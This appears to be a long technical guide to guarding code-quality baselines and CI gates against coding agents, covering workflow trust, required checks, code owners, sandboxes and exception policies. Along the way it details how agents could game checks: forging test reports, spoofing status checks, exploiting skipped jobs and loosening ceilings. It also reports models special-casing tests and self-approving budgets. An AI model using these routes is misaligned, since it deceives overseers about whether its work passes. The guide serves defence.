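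Two other events use a trusted version of the workflow file. The `pull_request_target` event takes it from the default branch. Until late 2025, it used the pull request's target branch, so an attacker could choose an old branch with a vulnerable workflow. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced the switch, effective 8 December. The `workflow_run` event, which GitHub (2021) introduced to start one workflow after another, also uses the default branch.

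Both events can give the job a token (a temporary password) with permission to write to the repository, and access to stored secrets. If the job then runs code from the pull request, that code can use the token and the secrets. GitHub's guide shows a workflow that checks out the pull request's head and runs `make test`. The commands behind `make test` come from the pull request, even though the workflow file itself is trustworthy.

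GitHub's standard checkout step now rejects code from forks (other people's copies of the repository) in these jobs unless the workflow opts out. This doesn't cover branches in the same repository, where agents usually push. From 2 December 2026, GitHub will also block `pull_request_target`, but only in public repositories that have no policy of their own for such events.

The ordinary `pull_request` event also treats forks and branches differently. A fork gets a read-only token and no other secrets. RunsOn, which sells CI machines, explains in *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions* that a branch in the same repository gets the usual token and secrets, because its author already has write access. A gate for agents therefore has to withhold both explicitly.

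For teams with an organization account, the best solution is a required workflow. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes how an organization can require a workflow from one repository to pass before anyone merges a pull request in others. If the agent can't write to the repository that holds the workflow, it can't edit the workflow. GitHub also ignores the workflow's path and branch filters, so a pull request can't avoid the check by changing only files the filters exclude. The rule blocks direct pushes to the branches it covers, so it suits only branches that change through pull requests.

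Even a required workflow offers little protection if its main step runs `python quality/gate.py` from the head. It needs to run its own copy of the script or the copy from the base.

### A sound gate job

A gate can use the following steps on any CI system:

1. Fetch the baseline, settings, script and protected tests from the base, and install the tool versions that the base specifies.
2. Check out the head in a separate folder and measure it with those settings. Give this job no secrets and no permission to write to the repository.
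3. Reject the result if it is missing, empty or incomplete, or if it belongs to another commit.
4. Compare the result with the baseline in a separate job on a clean machine. Let only this job report whether the gate passed.

The second job is needed because the head's code may run in the first one. That code could leave a program running in the background or change the comparison script on disk. The comparison should read the measurements as data and never execute them. In RunsOn's example, the trusted job saves the coverage report outside its working folder and accepts only a number as the coverage figure.

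Empty results are most dangerous for a ceiling because they pass it, as a crashed rule does in Ratchets. Zero coverage fails a floor, and an empty test report fails a never-regress list. The measurement should therefore include the number of files the tool examined. If the folder contains 400 source files and the tool examined 12, the gate should fail even if the count is below the ceiling.

If measurement and comparison run as separate jobs on GitHub, an agent's change that crashes the linter could still be merged. When the measurement job fails, GitHub skips the comparison job that depends on it. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists "skipped" among the successful results, so the skipped job may not block the merge. GitHub's fix is to add the condition `always()` to the comparison job so that it runs even after a failure. The comparison must then treat a failed measurement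 as a failed gate.

CircleCI, another CI service, had planned to report skipped jobs as successful. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company decided not to report them at all. This default is safer because a required check has to run before anyone can merge.

The reported result needs protection too. On GitHub, any person or program with write access can set the state of a status check, so an agent could mark the gate as passed without running it. An administrator can prevent this by specifying which app must report the result. If that app is GitHub Actions, an agent could presumably add a workflow on its own branch that has a job with the same name and always passes. A separate app with its own credentials, or a required workflow, avoids this problem.

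*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends tying each result to the exact code version, the checking tool's version and the environment in which it ran. GitHub ties results to the code version by requiring checks to pass on the latest commit. A gate can record the tool version and environment in its output, which makes it easier to see later whether a count changed because of the code or the tool.

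### Tests run the agent's code

Test results are harder to protect than linter results, because a test suite runs the agent's code, often in the same process as the program that records the results. That code can therefore change the results even if the agent never edits the tests, baseline, settings or script.

For example, when a test loads a product file, that file could replace the function that records failures. It could also write a results file with 200 passing tests and end the run early, or return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. The coverage tool has the same weakness, because it records executed lines while the agent's code is running.

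Requiring the test report to include every name on the never-regress list catches a run that ends early, because the missing tests block the change, but it doesn't catch a forged report that contains all the names. Where possible, important tests should check the product from outside, such as by starting it as a separate program and sending it requests. The assertions then run in their own process, which the agent's code can't alter as long as the two processes run under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

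An easy extra safeguard is to add a test that must fail, such as one that expects 1 to equal 2, and to give it a new random name for each run. If the report marks this test as passed or leaves it out, something has altered the results. This check would miss code that forges the result of one particular test. It would also miss a special case in the product code, like those GPT-5 wrote on ImpossibleBench, because the test that the special case targets really does pass.

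### Code owners and path restrictions

Requiring code owners to approve edits protects files that a gate can't evaluate by itself. On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file lists the owners of each path. GitHub automatically requests their review, but requires their approval only if an administrator turns on that rule. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub reads the list from the pull request's base branch, so a pull request that removes an owner still needs approval under the old list.

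Some details of the file can leave a baseline without its intended owner:

- GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax. It also assigns no owner if the named person doesn't exist or lacks write access.
- The last matching line takes precedence. If a line for all `*.json` files comes after the line for `baseline.json`, its owner replaces the baseline's owner.
- GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then in the root folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. If the team's file is in the root folder, an agent can propose a new one in `.github/` that takes over after the merge.

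GitHub recommends keeping the CODEOWNERS file in `.github/` and giving that whole folder an owner, so that changes to CODEOWNERS itself also need an owner's review. Harness, a competing platform, warns that it can't enforce code-owner review if the branch has no CODEOWNERS file.

Approvals also have to expire when the code changes. Otherwise an agent can get approval for a harmless edit and then push a commit that raises the ceiling. GitHub can dismiss an approval when the changes differ from those the reviewer saw, or require approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub describes dismissal as the safer option for teams worried about unapproved additions.

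Code ownership rules require the owner's review whether a change tightens or loosens the baseline. If agents lower the baseline in 30 pull requests a week, the owner gets 30 harmless review requests and may well approve a harmful one out of habit. It is better for the gate to compare the two baseline files, as described above, and to require the owner's approval only for increases and for changes to the settings or the script.

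A path restriction is stricter than an owner's approval because it stops a commit from reaching the repository. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes push rulesets that reject any push that changes named files or folders. They work only in private and internal repositories and their forks. They suit the gate's script and settings, which agents rarely need to edit. They are too strict for the baseline, because an agent that removes four calls couldn't lower the number in the same change. A separate program with permission to bypass the restriction would have to lower it after the merge.

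### The agent's own identity

None of these rules helps if the agent works under the account of someone who can approve or bypass them. A developer who runs an agent with their own keys gives it their own access to the repository. The agent needs a separate account that can push to a branch and open a pull request but can't approve, merge, change the rules or bypass them. On Harness, the list of accounts exempt from a rule can include service accounts, which programs use, so a team should check that list too.

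GitHub's Copilot agent comes with many of these limits. According to GitHub, the agent normally pushes only to its own new branch, or to an existing pull request's branch when someone asks it to help there. It can't approve or merge pull requests, and a person has to review and merge its drafts.

By default, a person also has to approve each run of GitHub Actions on Copilot's changes. Administrators can turn this off so that the agent gets feedback faster, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets. A team should turn approval off only if no workflow that the agent can edit or trigger has either kind of access.

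Another option is to limit which accounts can start workflows. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes rules that let a contributor have write access to the code without being able to run workflows. This stops an agent from running a workflow it has just written, but someone else then has to start the gate.

### What hooks and sandboxes add

Local protection can't replace these rules, but it saves time by stopping the agent before it builds on a forbidden edit. How well it works depends on the agent's software. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that Claude Code can run a hook before every file write and shell command, while Cursor's hook covers shell commands. Several other tools do little or nothing to enforce the permissions declared in an agent's definition.

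Few projects seem to declare permission limits for their agents. In Madatha's sample of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories, fewer than 1% set such limits, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. The figure for agent files is rough, because the program that searched for these limits was unreliable and found only 31 genuine cases.

A cryptographic stamp on the baseline would not stop the agent from rewriting it if the agent could read the key. Any edit would invalidate the stamp, but the agent could then make a new stamp. Madatha's own system has this weakness in the stamp it puts on a file that lists the installed agent definitions. The key is on the same machine, so the stamp detects accidental damage but not tampering by a program running as the same user, which can read the key.

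A sandbox is stronger than a hook because it limits what the agent's commands can do to files, however the agent writes them. In Codex's `workspace-write` mode, the agent can edit the project, but OpenAI lists `.git` and `.agents` as read-only. Hooks in Git's standard location are inside `.git`, so the agent can't delete them from within the sandbox. By default, though, it can edit a baseline in the project's root folder.

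OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how a team can make chosen paths read-only while leaving the rest of the project writable. Its example protects `.devcontainer`, a folder of settings for the development environment. A team could protect its baseline, settings and gate script the same way.

A sandbox restricts only the commands that run inside it, so someone also has to prevent the agent from starting without one. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI does this with a managed settings file that permits only the read-only and `workspace-write` modes. Even a perfect sandbox on a developer's machine doesn't protect the repository from an agent running elsewhere, so the CI gate still has to take its files from a trusted source.

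### cleat, a worked example

*cleat*, a small open-source set of ratchets for agent-written code, combines most of these layers. One command copies its gates into a project, records the existing problems as baselines and installs hooks for the agent. The settings are in `quality.json`.

One hook runs when the agent stops work and gives it any failing gate as its next task. A second hook blocks edits to the baselines, `quality.json` and the gates, as well as the command that writes a new baseline. This second hook would stop the change from 15 to 16 and the exclusion of the directory, unless the agent gets around it.

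The error messages also help protect the baseline. They give the file, the line and the fix, but not the command for accepting a new violation, because an agent may run any command it sees. cleat prints its baseline command only when running it can't loosen the baseline.

cleat also treats a baseline that is looser than the code differently in the two places. On the developer's machine it prints a note, and in CI it fails. Each baseline records where it came from, so that a tool upgrade doesn't pass unnoticed.

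By default, cleat installs only this local layer. Its documentation says the hooks can't stop whoever controls the machine from removing them. The command it suggests for a hook that covers all projects ends in `|| true`, so if someone deletes the gate's script, the hook does nothing and reports no error. cleat's rules count `|| true` in a project's code as a way of switching off a check.

The stronger layer is optional. With `--ci`, cleat writes a workflow and a CODEOWNERS file, and prints a command that makes the gate a required check on the default branch, requires code-owner review, and allows no bypass. The documentation calls this "the only layer an agent cannot route around". It also advises giving the agent its own GitHub identity, whose only permissions are to write code and pull requests.

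cleat keeps its gates, settings and baselines in the repository they protect. If the workflow runs the head's copies, an agent's edit to one of them can still produce a passing check, and only the code owner's review stops the merge. Running the gate from the base or from a separate repository would remove that dependence for everything except deliberate changes to the rules.

The project is young, with 13 commits, and includes no measurements of how well its layers protect the baseline from agents. Under its design, once the agent has its own identity, a developer working alone has to review each request to loosen a baseline and decide whether it is justified.

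## Who may loosen a baseline, and on what grounds?

Some correct changes add a violation, so a ratchet that blocks merges needs a way to grant exceptions. Suppose a Rust program converts the fixed text `127.0.0.1` into a network address. The programmer has to deal with a possible error because the conversion can fail for other text, but it never fails for this text, so calling `unwrap` is safe. If a ceiling on `unwrap` calls forbids it, the agent has to write error handling that will never run, and those lines then count as untested under a coverage floor.

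If nobody can relax a rule, people may also be tempted to get around the gate or remove it. *The BFD Gauntlet* (Pattison, 2026) describes the checks at Black Flag Design, where coding agents write most of the code for a team of five engineers. The company's rule is "No bypass. Ever." People can raise a threshold if they state a reason. The April rollout still included a forced push past the local checks, because the project had two serious known vulnerabilities outside the scope of the change. An exception for the one affected check would have left the others in force. In another repository, the stricter checks kept a developer away for two days while the team worked out which warnings should block.

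### Four policies

Teams disagree about who should decide on an exception.

| Policy | Who may loosen the baseline | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Böckeler | the coding agent, slightly; a person reviews the exceptions | the agent doesn't have to choose between obeying a limit and switching it off |
| Imbue | a coordinating agent, when the coding agent asks | some features truly need a forbidden pattern |
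| Notion | a developer, with approval | some friction keeps standards high |
| *cleat* | a person | agents write code faster than people can review it, and skip written rules |

Under Böckeler's policy, exceptions are an ordinary part of the work. A raised limit still applies, so the linter warns again if the code exceeds it. For the TypeScript type `any`, the error message tells the agent to decide whether to keep it and, if so, to suppress the warning with a comment that gives the reason. Böckeler found these exceptions a good place to start a code review. The policy therefore still depends on a person reading the changes, which is easier with one application than with fifty.

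Whether an agent should be allowed to loosen a baseline also depends on how it uses that freedom. As described in the section on ceilings, the agent often raised the complexity limit, the only one without a message discouraging increases. According to *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler left that message out by mistake. The missing message may not fully explain the increases, because complexity may be the hardest limit to meet. But the agent suggested good refactorings when pressed, so it had been raising the limit where better options existed. A team that allows such increases should have the agent propose a refactoring first.

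Small increases also add up. Ten increases of one take a complexity limit from 10 to 20, and if the limit covers the whole codebase, every function may then grow to 20. A cap on the total increase since a person last approved the limit would prevent this.

Imbue doesn't let the agent that would benefit from a looser baseline approve the change. According to the employee who reposted qntm's essay, front-line coding agents can't raise a count themselves, but they can ask the agent that coordinates them, which approves or denies the request. The design specification of Ratchets, Imbue's public tool, is stricter: agents may tighten a baseline but never loosen it, and an increase requires "explicit human action" with a justification in the commit message. The employee was describing an internal system, so the two may have different rules. The specification also calls the justification a social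 contract that the tool doesn't enforce, so the permissions described in the previous section have to provide the enforcement.

Sardesai and Teton-Landis report that requiring approval for baseline increases gives Notion "just enough developer friction", and that the main drawback arises when developers move files. They don't say what an approver should look for.

The delay is intentional in *cleat*, whose documentation states that "slowing generation down at the gate is the point". Leaving the loosening command out of its failure messages removes a temptation, but an agent with a justified exception then sees no honest way to proceed. GPT-5 cheated far less on ImpossibleBench when it could stop and ask for a person, so a failure message should explain how to request an exception as well as how to make the repair. The repair instructions can be very specific. For example, when someone adds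 an outdated method or type, the counting script *check ratchet* is meant to direct them to the replacement, such as `unknown` for `any`.

### Can a second agent approve the increase?

The four policies come with reasons but no measurements of how well they work. The closest experiment is Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, which is about spending. Ramp, which sells software for controlling company spending, had GPT-5.4 work on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a budget of 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When the budget ran out, the agent had to approve more tokens for itself or end the task unfinished.

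The agent approved the increase 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally. Neither figure shows how often approval was the right choice. The agent had little reason to refuse, because refusing meant abandoning a task it had instructions to finish. By contrast, an agent that can't raise a baseline's ceiling can still rewrite its code, so the experiment applies to baselines only by analogy. It is still a good reason not to make approval the default on a request form.

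Ramp had earlier given the agent a tool for requesting more tokens, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns. A team can't assume that agents will ask for an exception just because they can. The failing gate is the natural place to prompt them.

Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, which is closer to Imbue's arrangement. It chose 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens. Six models each saw the task and a summary of the work so far, including the files changed and the tests run. An approval scored 1 if the run would succeed and 0 if it would fail, while a denial always scored ½. With p as the chance of success, a model should therefore approve only if

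p > ½

The six models chose correctly in 49% to 67% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. Ramp writes that four of them approved almost every time, but its accuracy figures imply that all six approved only 53% to 59% of the runs. So the models did refuse requests, but they weren't good at picking which ones to refuse.

They were also easy to sway. When the prompt included a short recommendation from "a colleague", accuracy was 64% to 100% if the advice was right and 6% to 52% if it was wrong. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. This matters for baselines because a coding agent's request to loosen one is also advice, and it comes from the agent whose change needs approval.

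The models had little else to go on and no particular reason to distrust the colleague. When Ramp gave them the actual probability that each run would succeed, all six decided correctly every time. An agent reviewing a baseline request has an easier job in one respect, because it can inspect a finished change instead of predicting how a half-finished task will turn out. It should get the diff and the counts before it reads the coding agent's argument.

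Models can judge poorly even when they have a finished change to inspect, as the reviewing models in BOBA did. An agent's approval is probably enough to loosen a limit on file length, where a mistake does little harm, but a person should decide whether to loosen a security rule.

The approving agent's job matters too. *Workflow (Coordinator Agent)*, a file of agent instructions in the Ratchets repository, describes a coordinator that hands out tasks and writes no code. A separate judge agent checks each result. If the result fails, the coordinator discards it and starts a fresh coding agent, and after four failed attempts it calls for a person. The file doesn't cover requests to raise a count, but the judge seems the better choice to decide them, because the coordinator's job is to get through the task list. The limit of four attempts would also work for exceptions, since four failures to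 find a compliant solution are at least some evidence that there isn't an easy one.

### What a request should contain

A request should identify the rule, the place, the reason, the size of the increase and an expiry date. For example, suppose a project is replacing an old parser and has to keep both versions for a few months:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | `no-unwrap` |
| Place | `src/legacy/parser`, two calls in the adapter between the old and new parsers |
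| Reason | the old parser's interface has no way to return an error, and changing it would affect 40 files that the project will soon delete |
| Size | from 7 to 9 |
| Expiry | 31 March, after the old parser is gone |

The `bump` command in Imbue's tool, which raises a count, takes the rule, the directory and the new number. If the user leaves out the number, the command uses the current count. This default is convenient but risky, because the current count includes any careless calls the agent has also added, and the command accepts them all. A number chosen by hand can also be too high, because the specification requires the command to reject a number below the current violation count but sets no upper limit. The gate should check that the increase equals the number of new violations listed in the request.

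The reason should be something that another person can check. Good grounds include an outside library that forces the violation, a repair that would make the code worse, or a tool upgrade that finds more violations in unchanged code. The last is easy to confirm by running both versions of the tool on the base. "Needed to pass the gate" is no reason at all. (Removing a test from a never-regress list takes different evidence, which a later section covers.)

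A script can check that a reason exists, but not that it makes sense. Pattison gives a model commit message for raising a project's stylesheet size limit from 248,833 to 248,861 bytes. The stated reason is that a new version of React added 28 bytes of `createRoot` code. But `createRoot` is a JavaScript function, so it is hard to see how it could make a stylesheet larger. The example may be invented for the slide, but it would pass Black Flag's check, which fails only if the message gives no reason.

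A written reason is also useful later. *The Intent Debt*, an essay on undocumented decisions, describes an agent that fixes a bug by deleting a safety check. Afterward, nobody can tell whether the check was necessary because no document or commit message explained it. Raising a ceiling without recording why creates the same problem. Six months later, a clean-up agent that finds nine calls may spend hours removing the two that had to stay. Storing the reason next to the number, as well as in the commit message, helps because the agent will see it there.

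Expiry dates seem to be rare. Kairos' *HITL Coordinator* documents a service that sends override requests to a person, who approves or denies them. A request that nobody answers in time expires, and the service records this. But that date limits how long the request can wait, and a baseline also needs a date on which the approved increase ends. One way to do this is to store temporary increases separately and have the gate calculate

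ceiling today = permanent ceiling + increases that have not expired

In the example, the ceiling is 7 + 2 = 9 until 31 March and 7 from 1 April. If the two calls are still there in April, the gate fails the next pull request, whoever wrote it. A scheduled job should open a task to remove them a couple of weeks before the expiry date. The gate should apply expiry dates only to new merges, or a rebuild of last year's release could fail.

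Some exceptions shouldn't expire. Converting `127.0.0.1` will be just as safe in five years, so renewing the exception every few months would waste time. If adding a suppression comment also requires approval, a comment on that line is better than a higher count because it covers only that call.

### When agents send too many requests

All this takes a reviewer's time, and agents can produce requests much faster than people can read them. The essay *backpressure is all you need* argues that people who receive too many pull requests from agents eventually lower their standards and merge changes they don't really understand. That is an opinion, not a measurement, but Pattison does report a large rise in volume, from 255 commits in the first four months of 2024 to 3,635 in the same months of 2026, all by the same five engineers. If 2% of the 2026 commits had needed an exception, the team would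 have had about four requests a week. At 10%, it would have had 21.

The best way to reduce the number of requests is to look for ones that share a cause. If 12 requests in a month concern `unwrap` calls on fixed text, the rule is too broad, and someone should change it to ignore those calls so that agents no longer have to ask. For limits where a mistake does little harm, a team can let agents make small increases within a cap, then review the increases in a weekly batch.

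If another agent screens the requests, it is safer to have it return only those with something missing, such as the size of the increase, and leave the judgment to a person. Suppose instead that the agent judged requests as accurately as Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the six models Ramp tested without advice, which approved 72% of the runs it should have approved and refused 62% of those it should have refused. If 20 of 40 requests were justified, the agent would pass on about 14 justified requests and 8 unjustified ones. The reviewer would have 22 requests to read instead of 40, but about six agents would have to rewrite code that was fine.

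A team should also track what share of requests its reviewers approve. If they approve nearly all of them, either the rule blocks too much good code or the reviewers have stopped reading the requests. Sending them an obviously unjustified request now and then will show which it is.

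## How can a ratchet follow code that is deleted, moved or rewritten?

Sometimes an agent needs a baseline loosened for a change that makes nothing worse. Suppose tests cover 800 of a codebase's 1,000 lines, and an agent deletes 100 tested lines that the program no longer uses. Coverage falls from 80% to 700 / 900 = 77.8%, so an 80% floor blocks the change, even though the same 200 lines are untested as before. To pass, the agent would have to write tests for 20 of those lines, which are unrelated to the change.

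Moving a file can cause a similar false alarm. If a file with three old violations moves to another folder, a per-file ceiling has no allowance for the new path, so the gate reports three new violations in code that nobody has edited. All these false alarms have remedies, but each remedy also lets some bad changes through.

### Deleting tested code

The simplest remedy is the cap on untested lines from the section on coverage floors. The example codebase has 200 untested lines before and after the deletion, so the change passes. The cap leaves a loophole, because an agent that deletes 100 untested lines can add 100 new untested lines in the same change.

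Codecov corrects the percentage instead. Its feature request *code coverage drops when removing unused imports in Python code* describes a small case of the problem. Python runs a file's imports whenever it loads the file, so tests usually cover them. Deleting 20 unused imports from the example codebase would lower coverage to 780 / 980 = 79.6%. Fazzio (2023), in *Removed Code Behavior*, conceded that failing such changes was "effectively punishing developers for improving the codebase" and announced a setting to let them pass.

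Codecov's *Removed Code Behavior*, the setting's current documentation, lists four options. In its example, tests cover 9 of 10 lines. A developer removes three covered lines and adds one covered line, which leaves 7 of 8, so coverage falls from 90% to 87.5%. The default option, `adjust_base`, takes the removed lines out of the base before comparing:

adjusted base = (covered lines in the base − covered lines removed) / (all lines in the base − all lines removed)

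This gives an adjusted base of (9 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 85.7%, which is below the new coverage of 87.5%, so the change passes. The deletion of 100 tested lines also passes, because its adjusted base and new coverage are both 77.8%.

Rewriting tested code is a loophole because edited lines also count as removed lines, which lowers the adjusted base. Suppose an agent replaces 400 of the 800 tested lines with 400 new ones and tests only 267 of them. The adjusted base is 400 / 600 = 66.7%. The head has 667 covered lines out of 1,000, so the change just passes, with 133 more untested lines than before. If the agent replaced all 800 tested lines, the adjusted base would be zero and the new code would need no tests.

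| Option | When a drop in coverage is acceptable | Codecov's example | The rewrite of 400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `adjust_base` | coverage is at least the adjusted base | passes | passes |
| `fully_covered_patch` | tests run every changed line, and coverage of other lines is the same | passes | fails |
| `removals_only` | the change only removes lines, and coverage of other lines is the same | fails | fails |
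| `off` | never | fails | fails |

Under `fully_covered_patch`, a change that lowers the percentage can't increase the number of untested lines, because tests run every new line and no old line loses its coverage. According to a reply to the feature request, this was the default when Codecov introduced the setting. The present default is more convenient but less strict, so a team that uses it should also require tests to run at least 80% of changed lines, which would stop the rewrite.

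The setting works only when each pull request is compared with its own base, so it doesn't help with a stored high-water mark. If the mark stayed at 80% after the deletion, every later change would fail until someone tested 20 more lines. Storing the number of untested lines instead of a percentage avoids this.

A coverage floor on changed lines ignores deletions because they add no lines to measure, but it can block a move. If an agent moves a 100-line function into another file and tests run 60 of its lines, the diff shows 100 added lines with 60% coverage. An 85% floor blocks the change even though the tests run the same code as before.

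Some teams set a wide tolerance. Hidayat's *codecov.yml* sets a target of 78% for a project's back end and allows a drop of 5% for cases where developers delete fully covered code. But the tolerance applies to every change, so if tests cover 7,800 of 10,000 lines, a developer could also add 684 untested lines and still pass. The check on changed lines can't catch them either, because Hidayat considered Codecov's calculation incorrect and turned that check off.

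### Moving files

Each line in Notion's ratchet file names a file, so a developer who moves a file also has to update its path there. Sardesai and Teton-Landis acknowledge that this causes friction when people restructure the codebase, but consider it a worthwhile trade-off. The trade-off may be less worthwhile with agents, which can move 200 files in an afternoon. Notion requires approval for higher counts, so someone might have to approve an entry for each new path.

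A gate can update the paths itself. Git doesn't record moves, but it can infer them by comparing deleted files with new ones. By default, it treats two files as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. The gate then works as follows:

1. List the renamed files between base and head.
2. Take the baseline from the base, and transfer each renamed file's allowances from its old path to its new one.
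3. Count the violations in the head and compare them with the updated baseline.

When a file moves, the ratchet must remove the old path's allowance. If an agent copies a file with three violations and keeps the original, the codebase has six violations, and the gate should block the copy.

Git's default of 50% similarity is too lenient here. An agent could delete a file with 40 violations, put half of its lines into a new file, write the rest from scratch, and still get an allowance of 40. Requiring 100% would block many real moves, because a file's imports often have to change when it moves. A threshold of about 95% is a reasonable compromise, since it lets a 200-line file change by roughly ten lines.

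This kind of matching also pairs each old file with only one new file. If an agent splits a file with three violations, leaving two in one half and one in the other, only one half gets the old file's allowance. The gate could instead compare the total for all the files in the change, but then an agent could remove a violation from one file and add a new one to another.

Never-regress lists have the same problem because a pytest identifier includes the file's path. If a test file moves without any edits, the gate can map the old identifiers to the new ones and require the tests to pass under those. If the file was also edited, someone should check whether the agent weakened a test.

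A record kept next to the code moves with it automatically. A developer on Hacker News had maintained a central file of all type errors and found that people very often added one error while removing another, sometimes on the same line. The developer switched to a comment on each offending line, containing the original error message, a justification and two hashes (short codes computed from some content), one from the error message and one from the structure of the line. The long comments were annoying, but they immediately worked as a ratchet. The developer tried several times to go back to a central file but gave up each time because common refactors made its references too complicated to maintain.

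But an agent can also write one of these comments for a new violation. A central file is easier to protect but harder to keep accurate when code moves. A team can combine the two by keeping the comments in the code and storing a limit on their number in a protected file.

### Matching violations by the code around them

A baseline in a separate file can follow individual violations if it stores a fingerprint for each, which is an identifier computed from details such as the rule and the flagged code. SARIF, a standard file format for the results of code-checking tools, has fields for this. OASIS, the organization that publishes the standard, defines three that matter here:

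- `partialFingerprints` contains details from the checking tool that help to identify a violation. For a tool that looks for forbidden words in documents, this might be the word itself.
- `fingerprints` contains the finished identifier. The system that collects the results can compute it from the tool's name, the rule, the file path and the partial fingerprints.
- `baselineState` labels each result `new`, `unchanged`, `updated` or `absent` in comparison with an earlier run.

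A gate can block any change with a `new` result and remove `absent` results from the baseline. It also needs a policy for `updated` results, because each tool has its own rules for which differences are significant.

OASIS advises against using line numbers in a fingerprint but suggests including the file path, so moving a file still changes the fingerprint. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* warns that changing the path closes the old alert and opens a new one. Leaving out the path would prevent this, but then an identical line in any other file would also match.

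The choice of surrounding code matters too. In a discussion started by jamacku (2023), a developer describes a fingerprint made from the file name, the rule and the text of the line without its spaces. Changing the indentation has no effect on it. But if an agent pastes the offending line into the same file 20 more times, every copy has the same fingerprint. The gate should therefore count the copies and require, for each fingerprint,

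occurrences in the head ≤ occurrences in the base

GitHub matches violations using only a hash of the code starting at the flagged line. If the results don't include a hash, GitHub's upload script can compute one from the first 100 characters, not counting spaces and tabs, which usually covers the next few lines as well. This would detect the swapped branches in bradzacher's example from the section on ceilings, because different code follows the console call after the swap. But an edit just below an old violation also makes that violation look new.

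Since 2022, GitLab has used a method that identifies a vulnerability by the function or other block that contains it and the number of lines from the start of that block. Inserting code above the block doesn't change the fingerprint, but adding a comment inside the block before the vulnerability does. Its designers report about 30% less wasted auditing than with line-based fingerprints.

The table compares ways to identify a violation. The last column shows what an agent can add unnoticed if it removes an old violation in the same change.

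| Identified by | A line added above | A variable renamed in the flagged line | The file moved | New violation the gate can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only, with one total | passes | passes | passes | any violation of the same rule |
| Rule and file, with a count | passes | passes | fails | one in the same file |
| Rule, file and text of the line | passes | fails | fails | an identical line in the same file |
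| Rule, file and surrounding code | passes | fails | fails | an identical passage in the same file |
| Rule, file and line number | fails | passes | fails | one on the same line |

In general, the more exactly a baseline identifies a violation, the fewer swaps it misses and the more refactors it blocks. Line numbers are the worst choice because ordinary edits change them. According to OASIS, a fingerprint only needs to be stable enough that the team can manage the results wrongly reported as new.

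A gate can reduce the number of false alarms further by starting with the strictest match:

1. Match violations that have the same rule, path and surrounding code.
2. Translate the paths of renamed files and try again with the violations left over.
3. Match the remaining ones by rule and surrounding code across all the files in the change.
4. Block the change if any violation in the head still has no match.

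Each old violation can match only one in the head, so the total can't rise. The third step lets a function move between files, but it also lets an agent remove a forbidden call from one file and add an identical one to another. For a security rule, it is better to skip that step and have a person confirm the move.

### Rewriting a file

None of these fingerprints match after a thorough rewrite. Suppose an agent rewrites a file that had 12 violations, and the new version has four. A per-file count passes because the total fell, but a fingerprint baseline fails because all four violations count as new.

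The stricter result is usually fair because the agent has just written those four lines and could have written them differently, whereas an agent that only moves a file hasn't written any code. If something outside the file forces the violation, such as a library's interface, the agent can request an exception through the usual process.

A count is still enough for phasing out an old method, because blocking a drop from 12 calls to 4 would encourage the agent to leave the file alone.

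### Upgrading the checking tool

A tool upgrade can change the count even when the code doesn't change. In *Baselines suck*, Max describes upgrading PHPStan from 2.1.28 to 2.1.54, along with Rector, a tool that rewrites PHP code automatically. The upgrade produced 343 new errors in the same code.

To separate the tool's effect from the agent's, the gate has to measure the base with the new version as well:

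total change = (head, new version − base, new version) + (base, new version − base, old version)

Suppose the old version finds 67 violations in the base, while the new version finds 410 in the base and 412 in the head. The total change is 412 − 67 = 345. The agent added 412 − 410 = 2 of these, and the upgrade accounts for the other 343.

The gate can make this correction only if the baseline records which version of the tool produced it. GitHub uses the version number in SARIF files to tell when results may have changed because of the tool. A change to the fingerprint formula could also make every old violation look new, so the SARIF standard lets a tool write the old and new versions of a fingerprint side by side. The comparison should use the latest version that both runs contain.

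The upgrade and the new ceiling of 410 have to merge in the same pull request, which should contain no changes to the product. If the ceiling were still 67 after the upgrade, the next pull request would fail because of 343 violations it didn't cause.

An upgrade to the checking tool can also lower the count, for instance by correcting a false alarm. If the ceiling drops automatically and the team later has to revert the upgrade, the gate fails on code that used to pass. Keeping the old ceiling with its version number makes it easy to restore.

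Max's team fixed all 343 errors in one day instead of resetting its baseline. It helped that many errors had the same cause. Adding one type conversion removed 32, and six missing import lines accounted for more than 30 others. One attempted fix turned 6 errors into 99, and the team undid it within a minute.

Max, whom the post presents as the AI that wrote the code, argues that a baseline would have hidden these common causes. That is a good reason to look for them before resetting a baseline. A ratchet prevents people from freely adding to the baseline file, so the post's prediction that the file will keep growing doesn't apply. If the file is in the repository, changes to it do appear in diffs, contrary to the post's claim that a baseline never does.

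Fixing everything also creates work for reviewers; one of the fixes changed 2,358 files. A team can spread this work out by running the new version without enforcing it, merging the fixes in small pull requests, and upgrading once the count is low enough.

### Separating code changes from baseline changes

A refactor and a baseline change are easier to review separately because checking that the program still does the same thing is a different task from deciding whether the team should accept more violations. If a pull request moves 40 files and edits 60 baseline entries, a reviewer can easily miss the one entry whose violation count also rises from 3 to 4.

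It helps to make the move first, in a pull request that changes only file locations, import lines and the paths in the baseline. A script can check that every new baseline entry belongs to a renamed file and that

b(head, new path) ≤ b(base, old path)

for each rule. Nobody then has to approve the baseline edits by hand, which would remove most of the friction at Notion. The agent can rewrite the code in a second pull request, and any increase that the rewrite needs is easy to see.

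Agents should also remove unused code in a separate pull request, so that any drop in coverage has an obvious cause. Codecov's `removals_only` option requires this separation, because it allows a drop only when the change adds no lines.

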